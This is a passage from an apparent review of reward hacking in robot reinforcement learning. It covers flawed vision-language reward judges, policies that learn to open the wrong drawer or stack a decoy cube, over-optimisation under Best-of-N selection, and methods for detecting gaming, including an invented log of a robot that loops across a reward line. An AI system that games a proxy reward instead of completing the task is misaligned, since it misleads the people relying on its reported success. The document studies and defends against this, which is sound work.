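The first row helps explain the failed experiment. The judge accepted 5.3 per cent of unfinished clips (the false-positive rate) but only 0.6 per cent of finished ones, so an unfinished attempt was about nine times as likely to earn reward as a finished one. A policy can also earn false rewards more often than the false-positive rate suggests. Gumbsch and colleagues turned off random sampling in the judge's answers, so the same video always gets the same verdict. The errors are concentrated in particular situations, and an arm that learns to reach one of them can earn reward there every time.

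In the square nut task, false positives did more harm than missed successes. With the new instruction, the judge recognised only a fifth as many finished clips as with the old one, yet the resulting policies did better. A missed success slows learning because the policy gets no reward for that attempt, while a false positive rewards a failure, which the policy then learns to repeat.

In further simulated tests, the judge assessed success only at the end of each episode. Success rates were up to 40 per cent higher than with the original instructions, and on one task they approached those of policies trained on the true signal. RoboReward did not produce a useful policy in these tests, although its developers had reported success with it. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that its training on videos of physical robots did not transfer well to their simulator. A version of Qwen four times larger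 did not substantially improve the results.

A physical Franka arm was also trained to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the policy trained with the rewritten instruction had a success rate about 20 per cent higher than the one trained with the original, and did as well as a policy trained on the "ground-truth" reward. That reward was itself a proxy because it checked the position of the gripper rather than the lid. An attempt counted as successful if the gripper, which was holding the lid, came within a few centimetres of a target position.

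The figure of zero false positives needs some caution, because the search chose each instruction for its performance on the same clips. Those clips all come from successful demonstrations, so they contain few of the odd situations that a policy might discover. Some of the instructions are also strange. One describes a blue stick as red, and two alternative instructions for closing a box with its cover required the box to be lifted off the table. Policies trained with them still reached similar success rates, so a wrong description can pick out the right images. But the box instructions would also accept a lifted box that was not properly closed if a policy found a way to produce one.

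*Dream2Reward* (2026) takes another approach to unfamiliar behaviour. Its model learns from successful demonstrations to predict the next change in a compressed numerical representation of the scene. The reward depends on whether the actual change matches the prediction in direction and size. A robot that holds still in a promising-looking position should earn little, because a successful robot would have moved on. The researchers report less reward hacking than with judges based on progress, and better policies on physical robots.

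### Judging from more than one camera

Vision-language models can make the same mistake about depth as the people who watched the hovering hand. Students tested this in a project for a 2025 Stanford course, using the simulated Fetch reaching task, in which an arm must bring its gripper within 5 cm of a target. They replaced the usual reward with scores from Gemma 3, a vision-language model that received an image from a fixed camera. The scores followed the true distance fairly well when the gripper was off to one side of the target, with a correlation of 0.6, but the correlation was −0.2 when the gripper was in front of or behind the target as seen from the camera.

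The agent learned to exploit this weakness. In over 80 per cent of test attempts, the gripper ended in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, and only 7 per cent of attempts succeeded. The students then used a front view in half of the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. The success rate rose to 41 per cent, and 95 per cent of attempts ended within 12 cm of the target.

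A gripper 20 cm in front of the target may earn full reward from the front camera but little from the side camera, while a gripper at the target earns full reward from both. If the policy's inputs don't reveal which camera will supply the score, it does best by moving the gripper to the target. Randomising the camera angle applies the same idea to many viewpoints. This is easy in simulation, but a physical robot needs extra cameras or someone to move the one it has.

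This was a small project with few training runs, and even the improved policy failed more than half the time. Varying the viewpoint also corrects only errors that depend on the viewpoint. A judge can accept an attempt as soon as the arm picks up the nut, or overlook which object the robot moved, from any angle. *CriticHack* counts the second kind of error.

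## Can task success rise while the robot also learns the wrong behaviour?

Researchers who train a robot with a learned reward model usually check before training whether the model scores successful attempts above failed ones, and afterwards whether the robot succeeds more often. In October 2026, *CriticHack* reported training runs that passed both checks even though the robot also acted on the wrong object more often.

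A reward model's accuracy is worth checking. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. But a success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed the task but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the arm made little progress of any kind. The researchers determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward model did not receive.

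The arm used a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a short sequence of movements remains. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. The researchers then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5,040 attempts per run.

The reward was the probability of success estimated by Robometer, a vision-language model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained on more than a million videos, including failed attempts. Robometer based each estimate on the instruction and eight frames from the attempt. Its weights stayed fixed, so any errors that the policy exploited remained. For comparison, other runs used a ground-truth completion signal, which measured how far the middle drawer was open.

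The researchers tested every policy on the same 512 simulated starting conditions. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Reward in training | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 (2.5 to 8.9) | +11.1 (7.7 to 14.5) |
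| Completion signal | 5 | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |

Under Robometer, the success rate rose from about 17 to 27 per cent, but wrong-object failures also rose, from about 14 to 25 per cent. Someone who watched only the success rate would have missed the rise in failures. Three more runs with each of Robometer and the completion signal gave similar results. Over all eight runs per reward, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the completion signal, with an interval from 5.0 to 11.6.

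The robot learned to pull a drawer open more often, but sometimes it opened the wrong one. Most of the new wrong-object failures replaced other kinds of failure rather than successes. In five runs that started from a different policy, on another drawer layout, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

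### The same policies on a physical robot

The researchers then ran some of the policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm without training them any further. The physical cabinet matched the simulated one in size and position. They tested three policies per reward, with 40 trials each, and gave the starting policy 120 trials:

| Policy on the physical arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
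| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher for Robometer's policies than for those trained with the completion signal. The interval is wide, from 4.2 to 25.0 points, but excludes zero. The evidence for higher success is weaker, since the rise from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent under Robometer has an interval of −2.5 to 15.9 points and could be chance.

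These trials show that the behaviour does not depend on inaccurate simulated physics. However, all the training took place in simulation, so the trials do not measure how often a robot would learn the behaviour from physical practice.

### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

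On the starting policy's 512 simulated attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. The failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. Against the others alone, the AUROC was 0.914, but against wrong-object failures it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each type:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

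Wrong-object failures make up only 17 per cent of the failures, so they have little effect on the overall AUROC. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. On the other drawer layout, wrong-object failures usually did score higher than successes. The AUROC between the two was 0.372, yet the overall AUROC was 0.813.

To find out why, the researchers rescored stored drawer-opening attempts with different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle one still scored higher, at 0.747 against 0.602. Robometer's scores depended on the type of task but did not track which drawer the instruction named.

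Liang and colleagues tried to make Robometer follow instructions by pairing some training videos with an instruction for a different task and giving those pairs a target progress score of zero. But a random instruction usually describes a quite different scene or action, so the mismatch is easy to detect. *CriticHack* recommends training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object in the same scene.

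*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour, proposes testing policies with several reward models that played no part in training, but this may not catch the error either. It helps if the models make different mistakes. When the instruction named the top drawer, however, RoboReward-8B also gave slightly higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

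### Which outcomes become more frequent?

The increase in wrong-object failures follows from a simple model of training. Suppose a policy tries to earn a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies produce every rollout with the same probability and positive otherwise. The policy π maximises

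average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each rollout τ, with reward r(τ), the probability

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, substitute its formula into the objective, which then becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better.

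If β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome's share of the rollouts then changes by a factor of about

1 + (the outcome's mean reward − the mean reward of all rollouts) / β

An outcome therefore becomes more frequent if it scores above average, even if it never scores higher than success. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

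On the drawer task, successes had a mean score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. Other failures averaged about 0.18, which pulled the overall mean down to 0.32. With 1/β = 1, the weighted shares are

- success: 0.172 × exp(0.64) ≈ 0.326
- wrong-object failure: 0.141 × exp(0.61) ≈ 0.260
- other failure: 0.687 × exp(0.18) ≈ 0.822

They add up to about 1.408. Dividing by this total gives 23.2 per cent successes, 18.4 per cent wrong-object failures and 58.4 per cent other failures. Both successes and wrong-object failures have grown at the expense of the rest. Weaker penalties take the process further:

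| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 18.4% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 33.5% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 36.9% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 69.0% | 31.0% | <0.1% |

Wrong-object failures start to decline only when few other failures remain, because they then compete mainly with successes, which score slightly higher.

The calculation gives every rollout of one type the same score, but real scores vary. Strong optimisation favours the highest individual scores, so the lower rows are less reliable. The researchers instead reweighted all 512 rollouts by their own scores and chose β to match the rise in reward during training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, success rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. Reweighting only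 changes how often existing behaviours occur, while real training can also produce new ones.

### Predicting the result for a stacking task

The researchers also tested the rule on a second simulated task, making their predictions before training. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and stacking a decoy cube instead counted as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The relevant comparison for the decoy's score was therefore the target's score rather than the overall average.

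Robometer tended to give higher scores when the robot stacked a cube from the lower of the two positions. With a nearly red decoy in that position, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55, which predicted more wrong-object failures. Across three runs of training with Robometer's scores, the rate of these failures rose from 20 to 69 per cent. Training on true success eliminated them. The change in failure rate differed between the two training methods by 68.8 percentage points (interval 61.0 to 76.9).

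When the researchers swapped the cubes, the target averaged 0.73 and the decoy 0.52. As predicted, wrong-object failures disappeared under Robometer too, and success rose to 88 per cent.

In another set of runs, the target stayed in the upper position but some attempts used a blue decoy instead of the nearly red one. Robometer gave much lower scores for stacking the blue cube. Because the policy chose by position, it could not easily learn a different choice for each decoy, and the combined scores were higher for choosing the target's position. Wrong-object failures again fell to zero, even in attempts with the nearly red decoy.

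### A check before training and a corrected reward

This rule leads to a check that *CriticHack* recommends before training:

1. Run the starting policy and label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score the attempts with the proposed reward model.
3. Compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more frequent.

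The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 in a training run. On a physical robot, a person could label the videos. The check's predictions were correct for all nine sets of training runs, and the researchers made seven of those predictions in advance. The nine sets share two tasks and a few starting policies, so they are not independent tests. The check covers only failures that somebody has thought to label.

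If the check predicts a problem, the designer needs to change the reward. A heavier penalty for moving away from the starting policy slows the growth of wrong-object failures but does not reverse it. Subtracting the score under an instruction that names the wrong drawer does not help, because the resulting score ranks wrong-object failures above successes.

To solve this, the researchers use the simulator to edit what the reward model receives. After an attempt, they return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position and render the eight frames again. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer appears to have opened nothing in the new frames. On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

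In three drawer runs with the edited frames, success rose by 14.1 percentage points. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, but the interval for that change includes zero. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong-object failures fell to zero. The benefit also carried over to the physical arm, where policies trained this way in simulation succeeded in 18.3 per cent of 120 trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent.

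Two controls show why resetting the objects matters. Rendering the frames again without the reset still produced many wrong-object failures. The researchers also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes broke this rule, and training reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

The method needs a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can restore past states. Because the method hides everything that happens to other objects, it gives the robot no reason to avoid disturbing them.

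The full training experiments covered only two simulated tasks, and the physical trials used only the drawer. In a larger set of simpler simulated experiments, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 runs, which suggests that the problem is common but not universal. Training in these simpler experiments left the policy unchanged and adjusted only the choice among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise.

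### When more optimisation makes success fall

In some of those simpler runs, success fell. In one drawer experiment, training with Robometer reduced successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. Strong optimisation concentrates on the attempts with the very highest scores, most of which can be wrong-object failures. Among 20,992 attempts from the main experiments on the same drawer layout, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

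Researchers call this over-optimisation: beyond some point, further gains on a learned reward make the true outcome worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it in language models and described the true reward after reinforcement learning as

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. If both are positive, the true reward rises to a peak and then falls as d increases. In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the true reward that a policy could reach at a given d.

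Wan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that robotics had hardly studied how far a policy can optimise a learned score before the score stops reflecting how well it does the task. Two months later, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this for a simulated robot that uses a reward model to plan instead of to train. At each step, the robot generates 256 noisy variations on a trained policy's planned actions, scores the predicted result of each, and averages the plans with weights exp(score/λ). A lower λ gives more weight to the highest-scoring plans.

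For a drawer-opening task, one researcher compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which had the higher true return. When the researcher chose one clip over the other, the choice was right 97.6 per cent of the time, and the resulting reward model predicted such choices with 97 per cent accuracy. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with λ at 3, but never with λ at 0.1 or below. The policy that supplied the original plans opened the drawer every time on its own, with an average return of 898, compared with 216 at the lowest λ.

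The likely cause was the 55 pairs that the person found too close to rank. When Bakshi and Bose ranked every pair by its true return, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs under strong optimisation. A planner often chooses between very similar plans, so it depends on the distinctions between close pairs.

For small changes, the gain in the true return of a selected plan is roughly

√2 × ρ × σ × d

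Here d measures how far the planner's weights have moved from equal weighting, σ is the spread of true returns among the plans, and ρ is the correlation between learned and true returns for those plans. One reward model for a drawer task was 88 per cent accurate on ordinary comparisons, but its correlation was only 0.07 on the planner's own proposals. However, on a window-opening task, more optimisation raised the true return with every amount of training data that Bakshi and Bose tried.

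### Choosing among more candidate actions

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a learned score without further training. The policy proposes N actions, a verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights behaviour. Ignoring ties, an action that scores at least as high as a fraction U of the policy's possible actions becomes more likely by a factor of

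N × U^(N−1)

With 75 candidates, selection makes an action at the 99th percentile of verifier scores about 36 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile about 30 times less likely. The chosen action therefore almost always comes from the very highest scorers, and verifier errors can put bad actions among them.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used a policy called π0.5 on 60 simulated cases in which a robot arm had to handle objects safely. The verifier was a simulator that predicted the next five control steps and gave equal weight to safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to it. In some runs they shifted the predicted positions of objects randomly by about 10 cm, and in others they made the verifier's simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands. They then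 scored each chosen action again without the error.

In a frying pan task, raising the number of candidate actions (N) from 5 to 75 increased the verifier's average score for the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, but their correct score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it always did with an accurate verifier and enough candidates. In a task that involved handing over a soda can, the robot's successes fell from five in ten attempts to one in ten.

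The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results. Across all 60 cases, more candidates still helped slightly:

| Verifier | Candidates | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors (average of three types) | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Errors in the verifier thus removed about half the gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety.

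Rejecting every action with a predicted safety violation would not solve this, because the verifier misses some unsafe actions. Khattar and colleagues applied this rule to saved decisions with errors in the predicted positions. The number of unsafe actions selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this rise may reflect a difference in what they counted, since they left out 268 decisions in which all of the first 5 candidates had predicted violations.

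Choosing randomly among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely, worked somewhat better than always taking the top one. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent. With errors in object positions, it rose only from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent. Changing the balance between safety and progress in the score helped in some cases, but when the simulated arm responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent.

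## How is gaming found in logs and video?

A check before training, such as the one in *CriticHack*, can miss failures that nobody expected. After training, an inspector can also examine the rewards, positions and actions in each rollout, and usually some video. A reasonable inspection has six steps.

1. Plot the training reward against a separate measure of task completion.
2. Mark the time of every reward and look for regular spacing.
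3. Plot the robot's path and count how often it returns to the same place.
4. Split the return into its separate reward terms.
5. Watch high-scoring, typical and randomly chosen rollouts, from more than one camera.
6. Change the suspected loophole and see whether the score collapses.

A program can do the first four for every rollout. Watching video takes a person's time, so it helps to know beforehand what to look for.

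### An invented log

The following log is invented. A small wheeled robot has to drive 6 metres along a corridor to a charging dock, moving 25 cm per step. It earns 1 point each time it crosses a line 2.9 metres from the start while heading towards the dock. It also gains 1 point for each metre it gets closer to the dock, measured along the corridor, and loses 1 for each metre it moves away. Each step subtracts 0.05 points for energy use. Docking earns 20 points and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 200 steps.

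| Step | Distance along corridor (m) | Distance to the side (m) | Reward for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0 | +1 |
| 13 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 14 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 15 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 0 | +1 |

The robot repeats the same four positions until step 200. It never docks, and its return before discounting is 41.

A robot that drove straight to the dock would arrive at step 24 with a return of 25.8. The designer can calculate this return before training. A much higher return is a reason to investigate, since the robot must be earning reward for something other than the intended run.

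One log gives only one point on the plot of reward against completion. Suppose that earlier in training the average return was 10 and the robot docked in 40 per cent of attempts, and that the return then rose to 41 while the docking rate fell to zero. Gaming usually looks like this. Early in training, however, a gap between the two curves may not indicate gaming, because a robot often collects partial reward for some time before its first success. A broken docking sensor would also produce a gap, so somebody should check a few rollouts by hand.

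A single correlation between reward and completion is a poor substitute for the plot. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed proxies in simulated traffic, epidemic, insulin and video-game tasks. In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation across rollouts, even where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. In the corridor, too, early rollouts that reach the line are more likely to reach the dock, so the correlation could be strongly positive even as the loop became more common.

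### Timing and position

The robot crosses the line every 4 steps from step 12 to step 200 and collects 48 rewards.

A robot that retries after a slip can also collect the same reward several times. If the line were a raised strip and the wheels kept slipping back over it, the gaps between rewards might be uneven, such as 4, 9 and 6 steps, and the robot would drive on once it got across. The recorded commands help distinguish slipping from gaming. In this log, the policy commanded the turns that took the robot back, whereas a slipping robot would move backwards while its policy commanded it to go forwards.

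Regular spacing can also have causes other than gaming. A walking robot repeats its stride, so any reward linked to its footsteps arrives at regular intervals. If the corridor had a line every metre, a robot driving straight to the dock would cross one every 4 steps, and its rewards would have the same spacing as the looping robot's.

Plotting the path distinguishes these two cases. In a straight run, distance along the corridor rises steadily, but in the invented log it reaches 3 metres by step 12 and then alternates between 2.75 and 3. From above, the path is a straight line that ends in a small square. If the inspector divides the floor into 25 cm cells, a straight run enters each cell once, while in the invented log four cells account for 190 of the 200 steps. The same kind of plot would show the simulated navigation agent described earlier moving in and out of its goal radius.

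If the cells are too small, sensor noise scatters repeat visits over neighbouring cells, and if they are too large, ordinary driving looks like standing still.

Some tasks require a robot to return to the same place. A robot wiping a table passes over one spot many times, which is useful as long as the stain is shrinking. The inspector should therefore count how often the robot and the objects together return to the same state, not just how often the robot returns to the same position. For an arm, this means plotting the object's path alongside the gripper's.

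### Which reward term supplies the return

Splitting the return shows where the 41 points came from:

| Reward term | Invented log | Straight run to the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the line | +48 | +1 |
| Getting closer to the dock | +3 | +6 |
| Energy | −10 | −1.2 |
| Docking | 0 | +20 |
| Total | +41 | +25.8 |

The line supplies almost all the positive reward in the looping run and very little in the straight one. Recording gains and losses separately helps. After step 12, the term for getting closer to the dock adds 0.25 once per round and subtracts it two steps later. An inspector who added up only the term's gains would count 14.75 points of apparent progress, although the robot ended 3 metres from where it began.

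Breaking the reward into its components can also catch gaming that involves no repetition. The simulated arm that flipped a Lego brick could leave the brick upside down and collect a constant reward, so the timing and path would look normal. The breakdown would show reward for grasping and none for stacking, and the finger-joint record could show that the hand was open.

A learned reward model usually gives a single score with no separate terms. If it scores every step, the inspector can at least find when the score jumps and watch those parts of the video.

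### Changing the suspected loophole

The simplest test is to rescore the saved rollout with the loophole closed. If the robot can earn the point for crossing the line only once, the looping run's score drops from 41 to −6, while the straight run's score stays at 25.8. If both scores dropped equally, the result would not be evidence that looping had inflated the score.

Changing the reward does not change what a finished policy does, unless the policy receives the reward as an input or is trained further. To test the behaviour itself, the inspector has to change the surroundings, for example by moving the line a metre along the corridor and running the policy again. If the robot now circles at the new position, the line is probably keeping it there. If it still circles at the old one, it may have memorised the place, or there may be another cause, such as a fault in its position estimate.

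Any unfamiliar change can lower a policy's score, so the test needs a comparison, such as repainting a wall or moving the starting point slightly. If those changes lower the score as much as moving the line does, the drop from moving the line is weak evidence of gaming.

### Which rollouts to watch

High-scoring rollouts are the best place to find a loophole, because training makes behaviour like that in them more common. They are not a representative sample, so a fair estimate of how often the robot already exploits the loophole has to come from randomly chosen rollouts. Rollouts with a return near the median show what the robot normally does.

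Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a random sample. If a robot games its reward in 5 per cent of rollouts, an inspector who watches 20 has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At 1 per cent, the chance is only 18 per cent, and the inspector must watch 299 rollouts to have a 95 per cent chance. Programs should therefore search all the logs first and send unusual rollouts to a person.

Fatigue also makes video review less reliable. A drawer-opening run in *CriticHack* had 5,040 attempts, which would take 28 hours to watch at an assumed 20 seconds each. Few people could stay alert that long. One precaution is to mix known failures into the footage and count how many the reviewer catches.

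Even an alert reviewer sees only what the camera recorded. An arm can hide the object it is supposed to be holding, and depth is hard to judge from one viewpoint, which is why the simulated hand that hovered in front of an object appeared to be holding it. A second camera helps with both problems, but cameras don't measure contact force. A gripper that holds a cup gently can look just like one that is about to crack it, so the reviewer also needs data from force sensors, or at least the motor currents.

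Still images lose the order of events as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, point out that similar-looking images can come from different stages of a task. They trained models to estimate how far a physical robot had got with a parcel. The average error was 1.49 percentage points when a model received four images spanning a tenth of a second, 1.14 when the four images were spread over three seconds, and 1.10 when the model carried a running memory of the whole episode. A person reviewing a few snapshots faces the same ambiguity, though people may need less help than a network does to resolve it.

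### What to ask the reviewer

The wording of the question can matter as much as the footage. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, showed people five recordings of a robot making tea. One group of 18 estimated at intervals what percentage of the task was complete. Another group of 18 gave the robot a general score from 0 to 100. These are the average answers at the end of each recording:

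| What happened | Task completed? | Progress | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | Yes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | Yes | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Robot missed the stirrer, then went back for it | Yes | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Robot missed the stirrer and stirred without it | No | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Robot dropped the cup at the beginning | No | 23.4 | 91.0 |

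In the last row, the robot completed only one of six parts of the task, but people gave it a general score of 91, probably because they were rating its latest movements, which looked fine. People who estimated progress were not misled in this way. Their estimates stayed flat or fell when the robot stirred without a stirrer, and recovered in the recording where it went back.

None of these robots had learned to exploit a reward, so the study does not measure how well people detect gaming. Its results do suggest that it is better to ask "how much of the task is finished?" than "how well is the robot doing?". Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in workload or time between the two questions.

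### Progress estimates as a warning

If a model estimates progress throughout a rollout, those estimates can also serve as an automatic warning. In the invented log, the robot gets halfway to the dock by step 12 and no further, while its return grows from 3.4 to 41. A rollout is worth inspecting when reward keeps climbing but progress stays flat, even if the loophole is not yet known.

However, a model trained to treat elapsed time as progress might show steady progress for the looping robot simply because the episode was getting longer.

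ReSTEP, an October 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 3,156 recorded episodes (about 15.7 hours) of a physical AgiBot G02 robot turning parcels label-up or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 episodes the robot made a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object, and then recovered. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong.

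The model's target rises steadily through each stage and falls during a marked mistake, normally at the same rate it had been rising just before. If it had been rising by 0.1 points per frame, a 50-frame mistake would lower the target by 5 points, whether the robot made a minor fumble or undid most of its work. The targets therefore show the timing of a setback better than its severity.

Wang and colleagues' own model, REMORA, assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress instead of making a single estimate. If the images fit 30 and 70 per cent progress equally well, averaging them would give 50, which fits neither stage. REMORA instead chooses the peak in the distribution nearest its previous estimate, so the estimate can still fall when the robot makes a mistake.

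On the bottle task, 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes. REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when the researchers used the median of the same distributions. An earlier model, SARM, had an error of 3.5 points and ordered moments slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against REMORA's 0.959. SARM's estimates were much more jittery, which would make a flat stretch harder to recognise. The parcel results provide little evidence about mistakes, because only one of the 196 test episodes contained any.

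The benchmark's main gap for detecting gaming is that every episode ends in success. The results also average the error over all frames, so they do not show how many mistakes a drop in the estimate would have caught or how many false alarms it would have raised. A robot that had learned to look as if it were working on the task might be much harder to track than one that dropped a bottle and picked it up.

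### Vision-language models as reviewers

A vision-language model could process far more footage than a person could watch. Several 2026 works explore this, including *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an open model for judging whether a robot succeeded, and *FailBench* (2026), which examines how reliable such judgements are.

Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, made mistakes when scoring physical rollouts that people would easily catch. In one rollout, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel. The last frame showed the monkey held above the towel, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5.

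They then asked the model to describe the videos in detail, to check whether it reported events that had not happened. An inspector can do the same and compare the description with the log. If the model describes a release when the log shows that the gripper was closed, its verdict is unreliable.

Another easy test is to reword the instruction and resubmit the same video. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, a 2026 benchmark that *RoboJev* cites, is about models whose scores change when the instruction is paraphrased.

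The reviewing model should not be the one that supplied the reward, and even a different model may make the same mistakes, as the two reward models did in the drawer task. It seems safer to use a model to select videos for a person to watch than to rely on it to judge that a policy is sound.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues proposed automatic detection in 2022 because they found that gaming can appear abruptly as agents become more capable. In one simulated task, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but used average speed as the proxy. Policies with small networks merged the car into traffic, but policies above a certain network size stopped it on the slip road. Most of the cars were already on the motorway and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the stopped car made no progress.

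Four of their nine proxies produced this kind of sudden change, in which the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning. The tasks included no robot arms or legged robots, so how often this happens in robotics is unknown.

Their detection task, Polynomaly, supplies a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and asks whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. The detector runs the unknown policy, stops at regular intervals and compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in that situation. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

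JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL is the divergence introduced earlier. In the corridor, a trusted policy that has just crossed the line might drive on with probability 0.9 and turn with probability 0.1, while the looping policy does the reverse. The formula then gives about 0.37. The result would be 0 if the policies were identical and 0.69 if they never chose the same action.

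Pan and colleagues tried this measure and a similar one, the Hellinger distance. They combined the differences over a rollout by taking either the mean or the range, which is the largest minus the smallest. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Simulated task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
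| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

No detector worked on every task, and both averages were close to chance on the task in which the car stopped on the slip road. There were few policies, so ranking one or two differently would noticeably change these scores. The test was also easier than real inspection in one respect, because the researchers removed every policy they found ambiguous.

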